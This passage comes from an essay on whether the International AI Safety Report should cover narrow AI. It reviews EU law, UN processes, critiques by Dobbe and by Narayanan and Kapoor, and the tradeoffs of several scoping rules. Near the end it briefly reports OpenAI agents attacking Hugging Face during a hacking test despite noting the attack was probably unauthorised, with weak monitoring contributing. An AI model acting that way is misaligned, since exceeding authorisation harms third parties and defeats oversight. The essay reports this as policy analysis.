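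The AI Act is the main European law for decision systems. It classes many uses of AI as "high-risk", including software that screens job applicants, scores people for credit, or helps decide who can receive public benefits. Developers of these systems will have to manage their risks, check training data for bias, keep technical records and report serious incidents.

Those duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A law that came into force a few days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EU will therefore wait at least another 16 months for incident reports that could show how often hiring and welfare systems go wrong.

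Even after that, much of the information will be in files about individual products. A regulator investigating one CV screener has no duty to find out whether CV screeners generally discriminate. Researchers could find out if they saw enough of the files, but technical records often contain trade secrets.

### Negotiating about weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade, under a treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts is trying to draft the elements of a possible agreement and is due to report to a conference of the treaty's members in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text.

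The delegates hear from scientists and military specialists, but their task is to agree on rules. They might agree to require human control over attacks even if nobody has established how often existing weapons choose the wrong target. Armed forces also have little reason to share what they know about such errors during a negotiation.

The UN General Assembly addresses the wider military use of AI separately, in its resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*. This resolution excludes civilian AI, just as the one on the scientific panel excludes military AI. The military resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, which is useful for diplomacy but is not a review of evidence.

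Separating civilian from military AI is awkward because the same software can be used for both. A company might train a model to guide delivery drones, and an army might then put it on attack drones. The scientific panel could study the model's use in deliveries but not in attacks, although a fault in how it recognises people would affect both.

### Who gathers what

At least one expert review has covered specialised biological AI tools. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, published by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine in 2025, assessed their benefits and risks. It concluded that the tools available at the time could design simple structures such as molecules but not a new virus from scratch. Later that year, researchers used AI to design a virus that infects bacteria. They started from a known virus, so their result did not flatly contradict the review, but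 it shows how quickly a one-off review in this field can need updating.

The International Panel on the Information Environment, which scientists founded in 2023, does some comparable work on feeds. It reviews research on threats to public information, such as false claims online, but it chooses its subjects one at a time and does not publish a yearly assessment of recommender systems.

The table below compares the main sources of evidence on each kind of AI. It is incomplete, and individual academics study all five kinds.

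| Kind of AI | Who gathers the evidence | How often | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised biological tools | Epoch AI, RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience; the International AI Safety Report, mainly where AI agents run the tools | Occasional surveys; yearly in the report | Regular ratings of new tools, and tests of whether safeguards work |
| Recommender systems | Platforms and auditors under EU law; academics who can get access | Yearly from platforms; irregularly from academics | An independent review that compares platforms and includes countries outside Europe and North America |
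| Decision systems | Academics, courts, journalists and data protection authorities; developers under EU law from December 2027 | Irregularly, often after a scandal | Reliable lists of the systems in use, and data on what happened to the people they assessed |
| Driving | Road safety regulators, crash investigators and manufacturers | Crash data continuously; investigations after serious crashes | Comparable figures for distance driven, and an international review |
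| Weapons | Armed forces, mostly in secret; a few research institutes | Irregularly in public | Test results and records of failures |

The lack of an international synthesis probably does the least harm in driving. Crashes are usually visible, somebody is likely to report them, and regulators in many countries can order a recall. An official who wants safer cars may need better crash data more than another summary of published research.

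Decision systems are at the other extreme, with no regular international review. A welfare office may be about to buy software similar to a system that failed in another country, and it has no such review to consult. The evidence is scattered across court rulings, audits and newspaper investigations in several languages. Syntheses are best at bringing together scattered evidence, so one may add the most here.

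### The limit spreads to other assessments

Other groups have begun to adopt the International AI Safety Report's limit to general-purpose AI. The clearest example is the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, including researchers from AI companies and government safety institutes. They met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on which problems in technical AI safety most need research.

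The Singapore Consensus takes its definition of general-purpose AI from the International AI Safety Report and concludes that "narrow systems such as self-driving cars are therefore out of scope".

This goes further than the borrowed definition, under which some self-driving cars could be general-purpose. The writers in Singapore probably wanted a familiar example, but the example shows how a careful definition can become less precise as others reuse it.

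The Singapore Consensus is meant to inform decisions about what research to fund next. If funders follow it, its limited scope may lead them to pay for less research on narrow systems, which would leave future reviewers with less evidence. The effect is likely to be small as long as transport, health and social science funders support that research from their own budgets.

The Singapore Consensus shares the report's definition, but this is not much of an independent endorsement of the limit. Bengio sits on its steering committee, and two of the document's three lead writers, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, worked on the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The group describes its document as a complement to the report, so it was natural to use the same definition.

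### The case for dividing the work

Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues made the best-developed argument for having both a narrow and a broad assessment. Their paper, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), came from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative, and predates the UN panel.

They argued that no single process can meet every need, because the needs conflict. Involving many governments makes them more likely to accept the findings but slows the work. Covering every subject that some country cares about makes a report less coherent. Relying on peer-reviewed research makes a report more rigorous but leaves out the latest information held by AI companies.

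Pouget, Dennis and colleagues therefore proposed two assessments. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, with governments closely involved, as they are in the climate panel. Independent scientists would separately write a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI. They warned that the yearly report could lose speed, focus and independence if one organisation ran both.

A small team that has to describe the latest AI agents every year may be the wrong team to review two decades of research on credit scoring. This argument supports the International AI Safety Report's scope no matter how much harm narrow AI causes.

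But the argument depends on the broad assessment being good enough to rely on. It could be too slow, since a review that took four years might describe a ranking algorithm that the platform had already replaced. Its writers might also have to cover so many subjects that they could say little about each one.

The UN panel has worked quickly, but so far it has covered its topics in little depth. Its preliminary report has about 36 pages of main text, on topics ranging from crop forecasts to sexual deepfakes. A fuller report in 2027 could go deeper, so it is too early to call the division of labour a failure.

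The panel also differs from what the paper proposed. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues wanted governments to be deeply involved in the broad assessment, and warned that a purely scientist-led UN process might dilute the material on AI risks without gaining much political legitimacy. The panel consists of experts serving in a personal capacity, and its co-chairs brief governments up to twice a year. The overwhelming vote for its members suggests that most governments accept it anyway, but the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, does not.

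More basically, nobody seems to have assigned narrow AI to either body. The two assessments share a chair and several experts, both mainly cover general-purpose AI, and the United Nations panel cites the 2026 edition at least seven times. Some overlap is healthy because a second group of experts can catch the first group's mistakes, but a second review of general-purpose AI does not provide a review of narrow AI.

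The UN General Assembly lets the panel issue thematic briefs whenever it considers them necessary, so the panel could begin one on recommender systems or automated welfare decisions without asking governments for a new mandate. At least one member, the computer scientist Aleksandra Korolova, has relevant experience from studying how Facebook's algorithms determine who sees which advertisements.

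## Would another dividing line work better?

No other rule is clearly better than the International AI Safety Report's limit to general-purpose AI, because each alternative has serious gaps or is hard to apply. A rule based on use would cover hospital software but not protein-design tools, and a rule based on dangerous capabilities would do the reverse. The most practical change is probably just to add narrow AI that could help someone cause mass harm. Some critics object to any such rule, arguing that safety depends on how people use AI and cannot be judged from the type of model.

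### Safety and the wider system

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, made this objection a week after the 2025 edition came out. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) draws on *system safety*, an engineering discipline that has dealt with software in dangerous settings for decades. Its practitioners look for the causes of accidents in how software, operators, managers and written procedures interact.

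Dobbe uses "system" more broadly than the International AI Safety Report does, to include the software, the people who operate it, the people it affects and the rules of the organisation that uses it. He argues that the report's definition is too narrow because it leaves out remedies such as training staff, changing a procedure or banning a particular use.

Dobbe's main criticism is that the 2025 edition confuses safety with reliability. A model is reliable if it consistently does what its designers intended. Dobbe sees safety as a property of the whole arrangement of people and machines around the model. He draws on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety.

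A model's reliability doesn't determine whether its use is safe. Facial recognition software might identify people almost perfectly and still be unsafe, because someone with bad intentions could use it to persecute a minority. AI weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but they can be part of a safe system because airlines can update them with live measurements and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather. Both examples would usually be classed as narrow AI, but knowing that is almost no help in judging whether either is safe.

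Dobbe also calls the 2025 edition's main conclusions comprehensive and informative, and he agrees that technical safeguards have severe limits. He welcomes its recognition that system safety methods are needed but regrets that the executive summary omits this point. He complains that the edition does not explain how its writers chose which risks to include.

The 2026 edition moved slightly towards Dobbe's view. He was an informal reviewer, and one of its core writers, Shalaleh Rismani, had written a paper with him on finding hazards in AI systems. Bengio and colleagues include system safety analysis in a table of fourteen methods for assessing risk. But they still define an AI system as models plus other components, and they organise the risks by what general-purpose AI does rather than by where people use it.

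Some of their own evidence supports Dobbe. They cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong test scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. A reviewer who looked only at the test scores would have missed these failures.

One of Dobbe's arguments bears on whether the International AI Safety Report should cover narrow AI, though he does not ask for that himself. He warns of a "curse of flexibility". Software has no physical limits, so developers can keep adding functions until nobody understands what the program should do. He concludes that many safety-critical organisations may do better with simpler models than with general-purpose AI. A hospital following this advice would want to compare a language model with a small, purpose-built score, but the report assesses only the language model.

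A review based entirely on Dobbe's approach would be hard to write, though. If two hospitals use the same triage score but only one lets nurses overrule it, they have different systems in his sense. No international team could assess every such arrangement. A team would have to group similar settings and choose which groups to cover, so it would still need a dividing line.

### Which dangers depend on the model?

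Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They focus on misuse and argue that a model often lacks the information it would need to tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

Their clearest example is *phishing*, in which a criminal sends emails that trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email might only mention a deadline and ask the reader to open a file. The harmful part is the file, which the model never receives. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of known malicious websites.

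The same problem arises with disinformation. In research they cite, true but misleading information did about 50 times as much to increase vaccine hesitancy as false information did. A propagandist could ask a scrupulously honest model for an accurate summary of a news story, then add misleading context.

The essay is more moderate than its title. It says its argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents, and it accepts exceptions even for misuse. For example, child sexual abuse material is harmful however it is used, so developers should train models to refuse to produce it.

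Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The two sides disagree about where to put safeguards, but not by much, since Narayanan and Kapoor also think testing and training models is useful.

A better reason to study models is that some dangers depend heavily on what a model can do, whoever runs it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Any product built on such a model could offer that ability unless someone added safeguards. Some remedies also apply to the model itself. Researchers have found that filtering a model's training data can prevent it from learning some dangerous information about biology, which helps wherever people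 use the model.

The virology result also weakens part of the 2024 essay. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that information on creating pathogens was already easy to find, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the weapon. Troubleshooting is part of the laboratory work they called hard. An attacker would still need equipment, materials and practical skill, so the model's ability adds to the danger but isn't enough on its own.

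AI agents complicate the argument about missing information, because they can see much more context than a chatbot asked to write one email. The attack on Hugging Face went ahead even though some of the agents had noted it was probably unauthorised. Weak monitoring also contributed, as Dobbe would expect, so investigators had to examine both the model and its surroundings.

Studying models is also efficient, because many products depend on the same few models. Researchers who find a fault in one model learn something about all the products built on it. They usually learn less from studying a narrow model, because it does only one task.

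These points justify studying the most capable models as a group, but they do not show that a general-purpose system is more dangerous than a narrow one in a given hospital or office.

### Four other rules

Reviewers could choose which AI systems to cover by their use, their dangerous capabilities, the computation used to train them or the severity of the harm they might cause.

The best-known example of dividing AI by use is the EU AI Act's high-risk list. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) recommends that regulators focus on uses and their effects. It points out that software for choosing job applicants, borrowers or tenants raises similar questions about fairness, transparency and accountability. A single general-purpose model, by contrast, might write children's stories, draft contracts and fix computer code, and each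 use has its own risks.

These uses mostly share technical features, such as the model's size. Wang and colleagues argue that rules for general-purpose models therefore tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They are writing about regulation, whereas a scientific review can examine each risk separately, as the International AI Safety Report does. Their point still identifies an advantage of sorting by use, which would put a CV screener under the same heading whether its developers had fine-tuned a language model or trained a small model from scratch.

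A review that grouped narrow systems by use could also draw on clearer tests. Evaluators can give a loan-scoring model old applications that its developers kept out of the training data, and compare its predictions with what happened. The test has an obvious target and a known range of inputs, and other evaluators can repeat it. The target can still be wrong, as it was for the American health score, which predicted costs.

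The main difficulty is that somebody has to list the important uses in advance. People keep finding new uses for general-purpose AI, and some harm does not come from an intended use. OpenAI was using its agents to take a hacking test when they attacked Hugging Face, and listing "taking a test" as a use would have given little warning of the attack.

If the dividing line were dangerous capability, the report would cover any AI, narrow or general-purpose, that could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. Leading companies already use similar thresholds to decide when their models need stronger safeguards.

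Such thresholds are hard to apply. Bengio and colleagues report that tests had not clearly shown that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold, but the company could not rule it out, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. A cautious company can do this for a few models a year, but a review team would have to make the same judgement about more than a thousand biological tools, and the most informative tests might be dangerous or illegal.

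The rule would also leave out systems that do harm through ordinary abilities. The Dutch tax authority's model, for example, could only estimate which benefit applications were likely to contain errors or fraud, and that ability would not have counted as dangerous.

A **training compute** threshold is the easiest rule to apply, because a developer can calculate or estimate the number. But compute is a poor guide to harm. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that policymakers seemed to have settled "rather arbitrarily" on 10²⁶ operations as the point at which safety risks become serious. The EU uses a much lower figure for a different purpose, to help identify general-purpose models.

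Training compute is also becoming a worse measure of capability. Developers can now improve a model's answers by letting it do more computation each time someone uses it, which a training compute threshold does not count. Two models with the same training compute could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. Wang and colleagues argue that regulators should use technical measures of this kind only sparingly.

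**Severity of harm** is what most people ultimately care about, but it is the hardest rule to apply. Reviewers would need a good estimate of a system's harm before deciding whether to study it, and producing that estimate is much of the point of a review.

Reviewers would also have to decide how to compare frequent small harms with rare large ones. Suppose a faulty triage score causes one avoidable death a year in each of 100 hospitals, and a protein-design tool creates a one in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. Both have an expected toll of 100 deaths a year. Reviewers who ranked systems by their worst outcome would put the protein tool far ahead, while those who ranked them by expected deaths would treat the two as equal. In practice, the one in 10,000 figure would be little more than a guess.

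### The same four systems under each rule

The table below applies these rules, and the report's own, to four imagined systems:

- The protein-design tool does one kind of design work and could help someone make a toxin.
- The feed ranker chooses videos for a large platform.
- The triage score estimates how urgently emergency patients need care.
- The AI agent runs on a leading language model and can operate specialised tools.

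Developers trained the first three from scratch as narrow models. The compute threshold is high enough to cover only leading general-purpose models.

| Rule | Protein-design tool | Video feed ranker | Hospital triage score | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose and frontier (the report's rule) | Out, unless an agent runs it | Out | Out | In |
| Use (the EU's high-risk list) | Out | Out | In | In only for a listed use |
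| Dangerous capability | In | Probably out | Out | In |
| Training compute | Out | Probably out | Out | In |
| Severity of harm | In, if unlikely disasters count | In, if small harms to many people count | In | In |

The report's rule and the compute rule give almost the same results. Both cover the agent and leave out the three narrow systems, but the report's rule also covers the protein tool when an agent runs it. A compute threshold would be easier to check, but it wouldn't cover the additional narrow AI that some critics want included.

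A rule based on use and a rule based on capability each miss systems that the other covers. The EU list includes emergency triage, because a wrong decision can deny someone urgent care, but it doesn't include protein design. A capability rule covers the protein design tool but leaves out the triage score, because its only danger is that it can be wrong about a patient.

The feed ranker is the hardest to include. It has no obviously dangerous capability, and the EU regulates the largest platforms' feeds under a separate law. Reviewers could count influence over millions of people as a dangerous capability, but they would then have to consider search engines and advertising software too.

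Only the severity rule could cover all four systems. But it could also cover almost any widely used software if reviewers added up enough small harms, so it would exclude too little to help a team decide what to leave out.

The distinction between agents and narrow tools may also become less useful. *ReproBAIT* (2026) tests whether coding agents can build biological AI tools themselves, not only run existing ones. If an agent wrote and trained a specialised tool from scratch, the tool would still be narrow under the report's definition, because it would not be adapted from a general-purpose model. But general-purpose AI would have produced it, and the agent's owner could share it with people who had no access to the agent.

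### What the present limit makes possible

The report's rule is practical because it limits the subject to what the writers can finish. The 2026 edition cites more than 1,400 works, and although more than 100 experts contributed, only about 30 of them wrote it. Bengio and colleagues list a planning phase from February to July 2025 and considered evidence published before December, which suggests that the team had about five months for most of the writing.

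The eight risk sections total 51 pages, an average of a little over six each. At that length, new sections on feeds, hiring, welfare, medicine, driving and weapons would add about 38 pages, an increase of three quarters. They would also need different experts, since someone who tests language models for hacking skills may know little about crash investigations.

This is a good argument against covering all narrow AI every year, but a weaker one against covering any of it. The team could add two or three subjects and still have fewer than the thirteen risk sections in the 2025 edition.

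Limiting the subject also saves explanation, because general-purpose models have much in common, including how developers train them and which safeguards they can add. The writers can explain this once for hacking, biological weapons and unreliable medical advice alike. A technical introduction to all decision systems would be less useful, since some are short formulas and others are large neural networks. Wang and colleagues observe that these systems have their purpose in common. A technical review therefore suits general-purpose AI fairly well, while a review of decision systems would probably work better if organised by use.

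Covering the same kind of AI each time also makes editions easier to compare. Bengio and colleagues write in their conclusion that regular assessment makes it possible to track changes over time. A policymaker can compare editions to see whether the leading systems have improved at programming or mathematics, and whether evidence of real cyberattacks has grown. A review that chose its subjects by severity might cover welfare one year and driving the next, depending on the latest estimates, and readers could not follow either for long.

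The present limit provides only some of this benefit. Each edition covers the best systems of its year, so the series does not show how any one system has changed over time. The editions also differ in which harms they cover. A reader can compare the 2025 and 2026 editions' findings on cyberattacks, but cannot learn from the 2026 edition whether bias in language models has become better or worse.

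### Adding only dangerous narrow AI

The report could keep its present rule and also cover narrow AI that might help someone cause mass harm, such as specialised tools for designing toxins or finding software flaws. This would keep most of the practical advantages. The section on biological and chemical risks already discusses some of these tools, so the change might require one or two more sections. If the new material had its own headings, readers could still compare the rest with earlier editions.

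The change would also bring specialised tools run by skilled users into scope. A protein tool, for example, would be covered whether an agent or a trained biologist ran it.

The idea has official precedents. The British plans for the 2023 summit and the Bletchley Declaration both included some dangerous narrow AI. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has since urged the UK government to address the misuse of biological tools. But none of these concerned the report itself, and nobody seems to have made a detailed public case for changing its scope in exactly this way.

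Adding dangerous narrow AI to the report would require a definition of "dangerous". Dobbe's example of facial recognition is a difficult case, because software that helps a government persecute a minority could do enormous harm without killing anyone directly. Software that selects military targets can plainly help kill people, but armed forces publish so little about it that there might be almost no evidence to review. Adding only biological, chemical and cyber tools would avoid both problems, but it would leave out two kinds of narrow AI that many people fear.

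The change would also do little to satisfy the critics who signed the open letter before the Bletchley summit. They worried about software that affects people's jobs and loans, and very little of that software could help cause a mass-casualty attack. The expanded report would cover more tools that might contribute to a catastrophe, but it would still have no section on the systems that had already harmed Dutch parents and American patients.
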